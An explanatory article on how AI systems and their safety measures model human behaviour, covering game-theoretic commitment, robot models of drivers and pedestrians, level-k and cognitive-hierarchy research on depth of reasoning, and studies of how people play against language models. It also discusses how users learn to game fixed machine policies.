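# AI Systems and Safety Measures That Assume People Will Not Respond Strategically

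## Modelling people who respond to the machine

AI systems that work among people contain some model of what those people will do. A driverless car has to predict whether the driver in the next lane will brake, and a fraud filter has to separate honest payments from dishonest ones. Designers usually build the model from records of people who had not yet met the system or worked out how it behaves. Once people work this out, some of them act differently. Drivers push past a car that always gives way, for example, and customers learn which explanation gets a refund. Safety measures have the same weakness, since a collision guarantee or a misuse filter can be relied on only when people behave as its designers assumed. The terms used to describe this problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and many of the explicit models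 of people come from robotics.

### Policies, responses and commitment

*Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024), a robotics paper, gives both the human and the robot in an encounter a policy, which is a rule that specifies what each will do in every situation. The robot has access to its own policy but not to the human's beliefs about that policy. People act on those beliefs, which may be wrong.

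A player's best response is the action or policy that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to everyone else's, so no player gains by changing only their own policy. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show how much the outcome depends on who moves first. In each cell of the payoff table, the row player's payoff comes first.

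| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose simultaneously. Up gives the row player more than Down whatever the column player does (1 rather than 0 against Left, and 3 rather than 2 against Right). The column player can see this and picks Left, which gives them 1 rather than 0. Up and Left is the only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

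Suppose the row player commits to an action before the column player moves, and the column player sees the commitment. Game theorists call the row player the Stackelberg leader and the column player, who best-responds, the follower. If the leader commits to Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the payoffs are 2 and 1. The leader gains from this commitment even though Down pays her less than Up whatever the follower does. Merely announcing Down would not work, because she could always get one more unit by switching back to Up, and the column player would expect that. She can do better still by committing to a lottery, 49% Up and 51% Down. Right remains the follower's best response (0.51 against 0.49), and the leader now averages 2.49, while the follower's average payoff falls from 1 to 0.51.

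Deployed software is roughly in the leader's position, because its policy stays fixed while thousands of people encounter it and decide how to respond. The comparison is loose because Conitzer's follower sees the commitment exactly, whereas drivers and patients learn a machine's policy in pieces, from experience and hearsay, and some never learn it.

### Four models of a person

A machine could treat each encounter as a full game and assume that the person solves it. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives three reasons not to. The computation is intractable. A game between players with different goals has many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. Finally, people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. Designers therefore use approximations, which differ in how much the person is assumed to notice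 about the machine.

The simplest approximation treats human behaviour as **a fixed pattern in data**. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes this method, in which a learning algorithm predicts a person's next actions directly from the current state and their past actions. Researchers have used it to predict arm movements, walking, assembly work and driving. Such a model can be very accurate, but it does not separately represent what the person wants or believes. It therefore gives a designer little basis for predicting how people will respond when the machine's policy changes, unless the data include people who were subject to the new policy.

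A second approach treats the person as **someone who pursues goals with random errors and ignores the machine**. The usual version, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action *a* proportional to exp(β·Q(*a*)), where Q measures how well the action serves the person's goal and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. If one of two routes is better by one unit of Q, the model gives the person a 50% chance of choosing it at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and more than 99% at β = 5.

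Fisac and colleagues used this model to fly a small drone around a walking person, with a planner that kept the estimated chance of collision below 1%. They use β to measure how well the model fits. When the person swerves around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's map, the estimate of β drops, the predictions spread out and the drone stays farther away. The guarantee depends on the paper's stated assumption that "the human does not react to the robot". They argue that a person who does react will mostly step aside, which only adds safety. That is reasonable for someone who is trying to get somewhere, but not for a teenager who has noticed that the drone always retreats and walks at it for fun. The drop in β would capture some of this behaviour, but the model would treat it as noise and not as a response to the drone's retreat.

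Boltzmann rationality has faults even where the machine plays no part. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that adding near-copies of an option raises the combined probability the model gives to that group of options. With one route to the left of an obstacle and three similar ones to the right, the model predicted that 23% of their participants would go left, but 41% did. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) objects that people's mistakes are often systematic, while the model treats them as random. Better accounts of how people pursue goals are useful, but a designer cannot learn from them alone what a person believes about the machine.

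Other designers model **someone who reacts to the machine's present action**. The person takes the robot's action as fixed and chooses the best response to it, like a Stackelberg follower. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) explicitly assumes that the driver computes a best response to the car and doesn't try to influence it. Dragan notes that cars that treat people as moving obstacles may never get to merge, or may get stuck at a four-way stop, while a car with the reaction model can merge in front of a driver because its planner predicts that she will slow down. In a simulator study, the car earned a significantly higher reward with the reaction model than when it treated people as obstacles.

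The reaction model leaves out initiative and memory. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) observes that the person may lead instead of follow, choosing a move with the robot's reply in mind. *AToM* (2025) similarly criticizes models in which people only "observe and respond" and never predict where the robot will go next. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of memory by having people meet the same automated car repeatedly. The car was rewarded for slowing the human driver down, and its planner treated every meeting as a new Stackelberg game. Forty-five people online and ten in a simulator with a steering wheel each met it 36 times, on highways, at intersections and at roundabouts. At first the car's moves made them yield.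 By the last meetings, the online group passed it significantly more often, except at roundabouts, where they had rarely yielded from the start, and the simulator group got significantly further along the road in all three settings.

The remaining case is **someone who has learned the machine's policy and plans around it**. This person carries a belief about the machine from one meeting to the next. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) models a driver with two quantities: a slowly changing belief about where the car falls on a scale from assertive to defensive, and a quickly changing weighting of progress against safety. The belief shifts the weighting, so a driver who has come to see the car as timid drives more aggressively around it. The car's software observes only her driving and has to infer the belief from it.

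A person may go further and realise that the machine is reasoning about her beliefs. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) distinguishes a rational person, who understands this, from a trusting one, who does not. In its example of a robot and a person carrying plates, the rational person suspects a trick and is always reluctant to carry a plate. The robot should therefore bring two plates if it models her as rational and one if it models her as trusting. Modelling people as planners who know the machine's policy leaves out those who never learned the policy, those who learned it wrongly, and those who know how to exploit it but would not.

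*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a safety proposal, would have a robot model people as acting partly from habit and partly in noisy pursuit of goals. People's beliefs about one another reflect social norms in this model, but the robot does not assume that those beliefs are correct enough to produce an equilibrium. The proposal also allows for people's beliefs about the robot. Much working software uses simpler models. In July 2026, Mun and colleagues described planners that still frequently treat each encounter as an isolated event.

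### What counts as non-strategic

Strategic behaviour means forming a belief about how others will act and choosing a best response to it. Behaviour that lacks either part is non-strategic. This definition is hard to apply because a decision rule that doesn't mention beliefs may be equivalent to one that does. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018) therefore test a rule by the choices it produces, not by how it reaches them.

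A rule is strategic if it passes two tests. In the first, the other players' payoffs change while the player's own stay the same, and the rule must sometimes pick a different action. In the second, the player's own payoffs change so drastically that some other action always beats one that used to be best in every case, and the rule must change its behaviour in some way. The column player in Conitzer's table passes the first test. When the row player's payoffs are changed so that Down always beats Up, the column player moves from Left to Right, although his own payoffs are the same.

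Wright and Leyton-Brown then describe a large family of rules that can never be strategic. Each rule first reduces every outcome to a single number. A cautious player who looks only at her own payoffs and picks the action with the best worst case follows such a rule. So does a generous player who aims for the largest total payoff, so a non-strategic player need not be selfish or stupid. The generous player sees "10" for an outcome whether it gives her 9 and you 1 or the reverse, so she cannot use your payoffs to work out what you will do and then use her own to choose what suits her. (A technical condition rules out encoding both payoffs in the digits of one long number.) They prove that every rule that responds to its owner's incentives is either strategic or of this single-number kind, but not both.

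Under a later version of the definition, from 2022, a rule is weakly non-strategic if it cannot be rewritten as a noisy best response to an opponent who reliably favours clearly superior actions. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) built a neural network that provably meets this condition and fitted it to 26,553 choices from twelve experimental studies, including two large ones on the online labour marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. On its own, the network predicted badly, worse than a two-parameter model that includes some strategic reasoning. When they added one layer of simulated players who best-respond to its predictions, it matched GameNet, the strongest existing predictor. So people in these games respond to each other's incentives, and a model without strategic reasoning fails to capture this. However, the participants could see the payoffs, which few people dealing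 with a machine can.

In the same paper, d'Eon and colleagues prove that a component of GameNet can compute a best response, even though its designers meant it to be non-strategic. A flexible network fitted to data may therefore contain strategic reasoning if its inputs include the other side's incentives. If they do not, the network's predictions cannot reflect a change in those incentives. The same is true of a model that treats people as noisy goal pursuers who ignore the machine. The reaction model is harder to classify, because the formal definition covers games in which everyone moves at once, whereas a driver who brakes for a car already in her lane is responding to a move she has seen and does not need to predict the car's longer-term behaviour.

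### An invented example: early refills

In an invented case, a pharmacy uses a software assistant that grants an early refill to any patient who reports lost medicine. Of its 1,000 patients, 100 report a loss, 90 of them truthfully. The designers see that 90% of reports are true and make the refill automatic. Once patients learn the rule, 200 more falsely report a loss. Now only 90 of the 300 reports, or 30%, are true.

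With *x* extra false reports the share is 90/(100 + *x*), so it falls to half once 80 of the 900 patients who had reported nothing, about one in eleven, report falsely. Even after all 200 have reported falsely, more than three quarters of those 900 have not changed their behaviour. The rule has therefore failed even though a designer who believes that most patients are honest is still right.

A model that assumes the fixed pattern in the old records will continue predicts that 90% of loss reports will be true. A noisy goal-pursuer model fitted to the same records also gives 90%, because its formula doesn't link the value of a false report to the refill it now brings. The reaction model predicts that a patient will take a refill the assistant offers today, but it doesn't predict what she will report next month. The policy-aware planner model correctly predicts that the share of true reports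 will fall, but it may greatly overestimate the drop. If every patient wanted extra medicine, knew the rule and best-responded, all 1,000 would report a loss and the share would be 9%. A pharmacy that believed this figure might scrap the rule and leave 90 people without medicine they had really lost. To arrive at 30%, the designers would need to know how many patients had learned the rule and how many of those were willing to lie, and the old records contain neither number.

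### Gaming, adjustment and drift

A change in behaviour after a system arrives need not be a response to it, and a response need not be dishonest.

The 200 false reports are deliberate gaming. If patients instead guard their medicine less carefully because they know the pharmacy will replace a lost bottle, and 40 more of them lose it and truthfully report the loss, they are adjusting honestly to a safer or more helpful system. Reports then rise by 40%, which may strain the budget, while the share of true ones rises slightly to 93%. A flood that ruins medicine in a hundred homes is ordinary drift, which would have happened without the rule. Checking whether a sample of reports is true separates gaming from the other two, and a comparison with pharmacies that never adopted the rule helps to separate drift from both kinds of response. Fresh data may be enough to correct for drift, but refitting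 a model to gamed reports produces a new rule that patients can respond to in turn, a loop that researchers study as performative prediction.

Experiments can make the same separation. Mun and colleagues had 30 people drive 20 merges against each of three versions of an automated car, in balanced order. Drivers increasingly blocked the merge of the version that yielded predictably, while their progress stayed lower against the two less predictable versions. Practice is a poor explanation because it would have helped drivers against all three. Sagheb and colleagues guarded against practice effects by having their simulator drivers train without the automated car until they scored like experts. Whether to call what followed gaming depends partly on whose side one takes. The drivers earned points for making progress and the car was rewarded for holding them up, so a driver who learned to get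 past it hardly cheated anyone. People also adjust honestly on real roads. The same paper notes that they have formed new expectations about how closely they can follow other vehicles, and that they hold automated cars more responsible for avoiding incidents.

Economists faced this problem decades earlier. In the 1960s and 1970s, some forecasters assumed that a historical link between inflation and unemployment would continue to hold, so that a government could increase employment by allowing more inflation. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that the link depended on people's expectations, which would change with the policy. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* summarizes the Lucas critique as the objection that standard evaluation lets the policy rules change but does not let expectations respond. Workers who ask for higher wages because they see inflation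 coming are adjusting honestly, not cheating. Goodhart's law is looser and also covers gaming. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in a 1975 paper reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), held that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

Research on monetary policy also includes an early attempt to distinguish people's responses to a policy from drift in the economy. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a study of several developed economies by Andersen. In each country, the measure of money that the authorities targeted had a different relationship to the wider economy from the measures they did not target. A general change in the economy should have affected all the measures, so the difference suggests that people were responding to the targeting itself.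 The evidence is not decisive, because central banks do not choose their targets at random.

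## How many steps ahead people reason

A patient who wants to exploit an automatic refill only has to predict what the pharmacy's software will do. If the pharmacy expects false reports and begins to check some of them, she may start to think about what the pharmacy expects of her, and the pharmacy may think about that in turn. Depth of reasoning is the number of these "they think that I think" steps a player takes before acting. Economists have measured it since the 1990s, mostly by having students play short games for money, and they usually find one to three steps on a first attempt. The figure is fairly reliable for a group of people facing an unfamiliar game, but much less so for one person moving between games or for people who have had time to practise.

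### The beauty contest

In the beauty contest, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person whose number is closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a fixed prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guessed which faces other people would find prettiest.

Players who don't think about the others might pick any number, so suppose their guesses average 50. A player who expects this should guess two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and one more step gives 14.8. In the level-k model, level 0 players act without strategy and players at each higher level best-respond to the level just below, so a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

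The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If a group settled on any positive number, each player could do better by going lower. Eliminating dominated guesses also leads to 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 can do better than 66.7. If everyone sees that, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and so on down to 0. But a player should guess 0 only if she expects the others to reason the same way. If the average guess is 35, the winning number is about 23, and a guess of 0 loses.

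Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, objected to one feature of level-k. A level-5 player believes that everyone else is at exactly level 4, so the further she thinks, the more wrong she is about other people. In their cognitive hierarchy model, each player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

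f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps in the group. A level-k player knows how common the lower levels are relative to one another, but she does not realise that anyone else thinks as many steps ahead as she does. So she believes the share of level-h players is f(h) divided by the sum of f(0) to f(k−1).

If τ = 1.5, f(0) is 0.223 and f(1) is 0.335. A level-2 player thinks these two groups are the whole population, so she believes 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7, whereas the level-k model gives 22.2.

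| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the level-k model, guesses keep falling towards 0 as the number of reasoning steps rises. In the cognitive hierarchy model, they level off, because a very deep thinker has an almost correct picture of the group. She expects the group's average guess to be about 33.5, so she guesses about 22.3, and being able to reason more steps ahead would not change her guess.

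Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson distribution because each further step of reasoning puts more load on working memory, so the ratio of people at one level to people at the level below should fall as the levels rise. The distribution has only one parameter, τ. In four of the five data sets they checked, it fitted almost as well as a model that estimated the share of people at each level separately.

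### What people do on a first attempt

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the contest with groups of 15 to 18 people, who played four rounds for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. Among the 67 people who played with a target of two thirds, first guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody guessed 0. Almost half chose a number close to 33.3 or 22.2, and no more than 10% reasoned further ahead. Other groups played with a target of one half, and their guesses clustered around 25 and 12.5, as the model predicts. Nagel also tested whether people started from 100 and eliminated numbers downwards, but a starting point of 50 fitted the guesses better.

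The other half of the guesses fell elsewhere, and even a guess of 33 doesn't show how the person arrived at it. Later experimenters tried several ways around this problem.

One way to measure how many steps ahead people reason is to watch the same person play many games. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson did this in 1994 with ten games in which each player had three actions. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, report that roughly 25% of the players were at level 1, 50% were at level 2, 25% played the Nash equilibrium, and almost nobody was at level 0. Stahl and Wilson's second experiment, described in *On Players Models of Other Players* (1995), used twelve games and gave players no feedback between them. They added a "worldly" type, who knows that the other types exist but thinks that she alone knows it. They found little sign of anyone who correctly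 allowed for all the types, including other worldly players.

Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford (2006) designed games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different guess. Each of two players has a range of permitted guesses and a personal target, and earns more the closer her guess is to her target times the other player's guess. Suppose you may guess from 300 to 900 with a target of 1.3, while your opponent may guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7. At level 1, you assume he guesses at random and averages 300, so you guess 390. At level 2, you assume he is at level 1. He would expect you to average 600 and would therefore guess 420, so you guess 546. A player is unlikely to guess 546 by accident, and even less likely to match the level-2 number in game after game. Costa-Gomes and Crawford used 16 such games and also recorded which payoff information each player looked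 up. According to Georganas and colleagues, a fairly large percentage of the players chose exactly the number that one of the levels predicts.

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, simplified the task instead. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20, the best response to 20 is 19, and the best response to 19 is 18, so the arithmetic is easy. They gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table shows each request's average payoff against this group, calculated from the shares in the second column.

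| Request | Students | Nash equilibrium | Average payoff (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |

The remaining 13% asked for 14 or less. Altogether, 74% asked for 19, 18 or 17, which correspond to one, two and three steps. The students had to explain their choices afterwards, without warning, and most of this group described this kind of step-by-step reasoning. Only one described a fourth step. Many of those who had asked for less than 17 said they were guessing. People may not have reasoned further because 20 was not a salient enough starting point, or because they disliked giving up certain money to go lower. Arad and Rubinstein tested both ideas with variants of the game, and neither variant made people reason further.

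First attempts were shallow in three quite different designs. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* also concludes that initial responses often depart systematically from equilibrium and that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict them better. But the depth of reasoning varies widely between groups. Across 24 beauty contests, Camerer and colleagues' estimates of τ have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was close to 0 for students at a community college, 1.0 for chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. It was 3.0 for the 7,884 newspaper readers who chose to enter a printed version of the contest. People who set out to get round a misuse filter are self-selected too, so an average taken from ordinary users probably understates how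 far ahead these people think.

Shallow reasoning can also produce results that look sophisticated. In a market entry game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is usually close to the number the market can hold, even though the players cannot communicate and have had no practice. Daniel Kahneman, who saw this in pilot experiments, wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". The cognitive hierarchy model explains most of this coordination with one or two steps of reasoning. Level 2 players enter when they expect too few others to enter and stay out when they expect too many, which offsets the errors of lower-level players. So if drivers divide neatly between two routes, a traffic planner cannot conclude that each driver has worked out the equilibrium.

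### Whether depth is a stable trait

If a person's depth of reasoning were a stable trait, a designer could measure it once and use it to predict what that person does elsewhere. Early evidence supported this, but only weakly. Stahl and Wilson classified 48 players from nine games and then looked at three more. For 35 of the players, the later games left at least a 15% probability that the player was still the same type, which is a low threshold for stability. In a later study with 22 similar games, people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in their level in the second half, according to a figure that Georganas and colleagues got from Camerer.

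Georganas and colleagues tested whether a person's level, the number of steps ahead they reason, stays the same from game to game. Their participants played four "undercutting" games, shown as payoff tables, and six of the two-person guessing games that Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used. Individual levels were moderately persistent across the undercutting games but not at all across the guessing games. A player who appeared to reason more steps ahead than another in one guessing game was no more likely to do so in the next.

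The guessing games also raise doubt about whether players were computing best responses at all. Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of one game so that a player had a guess that was best whatever the opponent did. Hardly anyone chose it, and the overall pattern of guesses did not change significantly. Their participants also made the exact guesses that level-k predicts much less often than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's had. They think this is probably because the earlier participants received longer instructions and had to pass a test in which they calculated best responses for both players. That training may have produced some of the level-k behaviour recorded in the earlier experiment. Georganas and colleagues conclude that level-k is one of several rules of thumb people use, and that only some situations trigger it.

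People's levels are even less consistent across games that differ more. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, cite a 2019 study in which Cerigioni and co-authors found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in beauty contests, so one level accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. In a ring game, four players sit in a circle, and each player's payoff depends on her own action and her neighbour's. One player has an action that is best whatever anyone else does. The player before him has to predict his action and respond to it, the player before her has to predict that response, and so on round the ring.

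Chen and colleagues suspected that much of the instability came from people's changing beliefs about their opponents. They had people play ring games and guessing games against computers and told them that the computers were fully rational. The same people also played against choices that human participants had made earlier. Against the computers, about 38% showed the same level in both kinds of game, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance. Against human choices, the agreement was no better than chance. People's rankings were more stable than their levels. When people played the computers, the order of two randomly chosen people's levels stayed the same across the two games more than three times as often as it reversed. Against human choices, the order also stayed the same more often than it reversed, but by a smaller margin.

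A person's capacity to reason ahead, rather than her behaviour, does seem to be stable. This is clearest when the experimenter fixes what she believes about the other side, which nobody does outside the laboratory. Even with those beliefs fixed, most people's exact level changed from one kind of game to the other.

### Why observed depth is a lower bound

A person who could easily take five steps has no reason to do so if she expects everyone else to take one. In the beauty contest she should guess about 22, the same as a person who can manage only two steps, so her guess shows only the minimum number of steps she can take. *Reasoning About Bounded Reasoning*, a Berlin School of Economics study by Shuige Liu and Gabriel Ziegler, makes this point formally and concludes that stopping early is rational for a player who expects the others to stop early. The payoffs in the experiments support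 this. In Nagel's first round with a target of two thirds, the best guess was about 25, within the range Nagel counts as two steps. In the 11–20 game, the students who asked for 17 made the request that paid best against their classmates, and one more step would have cost them 0.6 shekels on average.

If people's beliefs about their opponents limit how many steps they reason, that number should change when the opponent changes. Agranov and co-authors (2012) tested this in a beauty contest where participants faced each other, graduate students in economics, or players who picked numbers at random. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) reports that the average number of steps changed with the opponent. When Georganas and colleagues let people play against whoever had scored highest on a set of quizzes, only some changed their strategy, and neither their own quiz scores nor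 the number of steps they usually took predicted who would. People presumably also vary in how they respond to software, including language models, since they hold very different views of how far such a system reasons.

Alaoui and Penta add incentives to the account. In their model, a person takes another step of reasoning as long as the step is worth at least as much as the mental effort it takes. Suppose each step is worth 3 to her, and the effort for successive steps is 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the same scale. She stops after two steps. If the stakes rise so that each step is worth 5, she takes a third. She acts on all the steps she has taken if she considers her opponent more sophisticated than herself, and on fewer if she considers the opponent less sophisticated.

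They tested this with a modified 11–20 game in which players who tied each received a small bonus, so that the chain of best responses stops at 11 instead of looping back to 20. They grouped participants by field of study (humanities or mathematics and sciences) or by test score, and told them which group their opponent came from. In some rounds they raised the reward for undercutting the opponent by exactly one. People played as if they had taken more steps when the reward was higher and when they thought the opponent was more sophisticated. In another treatment, people played against choices that members of the other group had made when playing each other, so a mathematics student, for example, no longer had to consider what a humanities student would expect of a mathematician. These results also went in the direction the model predicts, so people's choices also depend on what they think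 the opponent thinks of them. Changing the opponent had a larger effect when incentives were weaker.

Camerer and colleagues also report that people reasoned more steps ahead when more money was at stake. In a version of the beauty contest with an equilibrium of 72, τ was about twice as high when people played for $4 a round as when they played for $1. Only 14 people played for the higher amount, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Alaoui and Penta's. The stakes in both experiments were far lower than they are for someone who wants a loan or a visa.

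### What predicts a person's level

Some of the differences between people are related to cognitive skills. Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024), in *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, had 141 students play the beauty contest repeatedly in groups of three, with a target of 70% of the average. The students then took a test of abstract reasoning and a test of practical judgment at work. Better scores on either test predicted a higher level of reasoning in the game, though the effect of judgment was about half that of reasoning ability. When the model included both scores, only reasoning ability still predicted a student's level.

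The students with higher reasoning ability were more likely to guess 0, whereas those with better judgment were less likely to. While other people are still learning, 0 is often a bad guess. Suppose your two opponents choose 30 and 20. If you choose 0, the target is 11.7 and the player who chose 20 wins. If you choose 14, the target is 14.9 and you win. Knowing the equilibrium is useful only if you can also judge how close the other players are to it.

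Other evidence on ability is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that people who did well on tests of cognitive reflection and reasoning backwards from the end of a game also showed higher levels, but short-term memory made no significant difference. The quizzes that Georganas and colleagues used mostly predicted nothing. A designer who knows a user's education or test scores would have only a little information about how many steps ahead the user will reason in a new situation.

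### Learning over repeated play

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. With a target of two thirds, the median guess started between 28 and 35, depending on the group, and fell to between 3 and 10 by the last round. Guesses fell mainly because people started their reasoning from a lower number, rather than because they learned to think further ahead. When Nagel measured each person's steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was two steps in every round.

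This means that a group can get most of the way to equilibrium without anyone in it reasoning more steps ahead. If everyone took two steps from the last average, the average would shrink by more than half each round, from 37 to 16, then to 7, then to 3. Nagel's own explanation is simpler. She proposes that people adjusted downwards if they had guessed too high relative to the last average, and upwards if they had guessed too low. About 73% of the changes fitted this rule, which doesn't require anybody to think about what others believe. However, the share of people at three steps rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth, which is some sign of deeper reasoning.

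Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, find a clearer increase over a longer period. They had 394 students play 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each against a randomly chosen partner. In every round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each round there was a 75% chance of another one with the same partner. Students chose a complete plan for each game from a list of ten, such as "always defect" or "cooperate first, then copy the other player". In the first and last games they also estimated how likely others were to choose each plan, and they earned money for accuracy.

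The stated beliefs matter because people can choose the same plan for different reasons. A level 1 student may decide to always defect because she thinks others choose plans at random. A level 2 student may do the same because she expects others to have reasoned that way and to defect. Gill and Rosokha counted a student as being at a level only if both her plan and her beliefs fitted it, within a margin of error. Between the first game and the twenty-fifth, the share who fitted only level 2 rose from 20.1% to 32.7%, and the share who fitted only level 1 fell from 14.7% to 7.6%. Many of the rest fitted both levels, and about a third fitted neither. Higher reasoning ability again predicted level 2. Gill and Rosokha did not look for levels above 2, so it is unknown whether some students reasoned more steps ahead.

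Whether the students at level 2 were less cooperative than the others depended on the payoffs. When mutual cooperation paid little more than mutual defection, 84% of them chose to always defect in the first game. When it paid nearly twice as much, none of them chose a plan that began with defection, and 36% chose to always cooperate. A designer who makes honest use the best response has less to fear from users who think further ahead.

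People do not always learn from playing a game repeatedly. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, had people play that game several times and found little learning at best. One likely reason is that the game's equilibrium requires players to randomize over six different requests, so they have no single right request to settle on. In the beauty contest, by contrast, players can see from each round's result which way to move their guesses.

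### What a designer may infer

The best response to a deployed machine stays the same as long as the machine's policy does. The closest parallel is the version of Nagel's guessing game with a target of four thirds of the average, where guesses climbed and the best guess was 100 from the second round on. The share of players choosing 100 rose from 16% in the second round to 59% in the third and 68% in the fourth. In the two-thirds game, where the best guess kept moving, only one of the 67 players had guessed below 1 by the end.

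Users need only one step of strategic reasoning to exploit a fixed rule. A patient can do it after seeing the assistant approve a few reports, and a population that scored at level 1 on a test of strategic reasoning could exploit the rule fully. The drivers who learned to get past Sagheb and colleagues' automated car didn't need to reason about the car's model of them. Deeper reasoning becomes useful when the designers respond, for instance by retraining the filter every month on recent cases, because users who expect the retraining can change their behavior before it happens.

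An average of about 1.5 steps is a sensible launch-day forecast for a large group of ordinary users with little at stake. It does not extend to the sixth month, because by then people have seen what the system does and no longer have to work it out, and those with the most to gain have had a reason to keep trying. The forecast that everyone eventually becomes a deep strategist is no better supported. Even after 25 games, only about a third of Gill and Rosokha's students clearly fitted level 2, and about a third of Nagel's players still did not choose 100 in the last round. Some of them wrote that a share of the prize was too small to make the obvious answer worth giving. How much depth to assume between these two forecasts depends on how much harm would come from assuming too little or too much.

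Laboratory sessions are short (Nagel's took about 45 minutes), so designers have to collect evidence about behaviour over longer periods themselves. A useful test would bring the same people back several times, show them what their earlier choices got them, and pay them for getting more out of the system. If their behaviour is still changing in the last session, the test was too short to show where that behaviour will end up.

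## What people and language models expect of each other

In most experiments on depth of reasoning, people play against other people, whom they have dealt with all their lives. They have much less experience with language models, and a model has to rely on what it learned about people in training. Researchers have now used the same kinds of games to study what people and models expect of each other. Some people expect a language model to be more rational than a human opponent. People also tend to expect AI partners to be about as cooperative as humans, but many of them, at least in the United States, return an AI's cooperation less often than a human's. Some models treat ordinary students as near-perfect reasoners, while others underestimate how deeply they reason.

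### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the beauty contest in groups of three, where the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, with a £3 prize each time. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7 points on average.

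Much of the difference comes from students who guessed 0, the Nash equilibrium. Of the 72 students, three (4.2%) guessed 0 against other students and eleven (15.3%) did against the models. Without the zeros, the average guess is 30.5 against students and 27.2 against the models. Six of the eleven said the models could reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number as everyone else and sharing the prize. This is odd because the group wins £3 in total whatever its members do.

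Students who reasoned well seem to account for a large part of the shift. In a two-player version of the contest, the lower guess always wins, so 0 can never lose. Barak and Costa-Gomes classed students as strong reasoners if they chose 0 in at least one such contest, won when shown the other players' numbers, and made a guess that fitted their own predictions about other students. About 36% of this group guessed 0 against the models, compared with 10% of the rest. The difference is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066), and the paper gives the size of the group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

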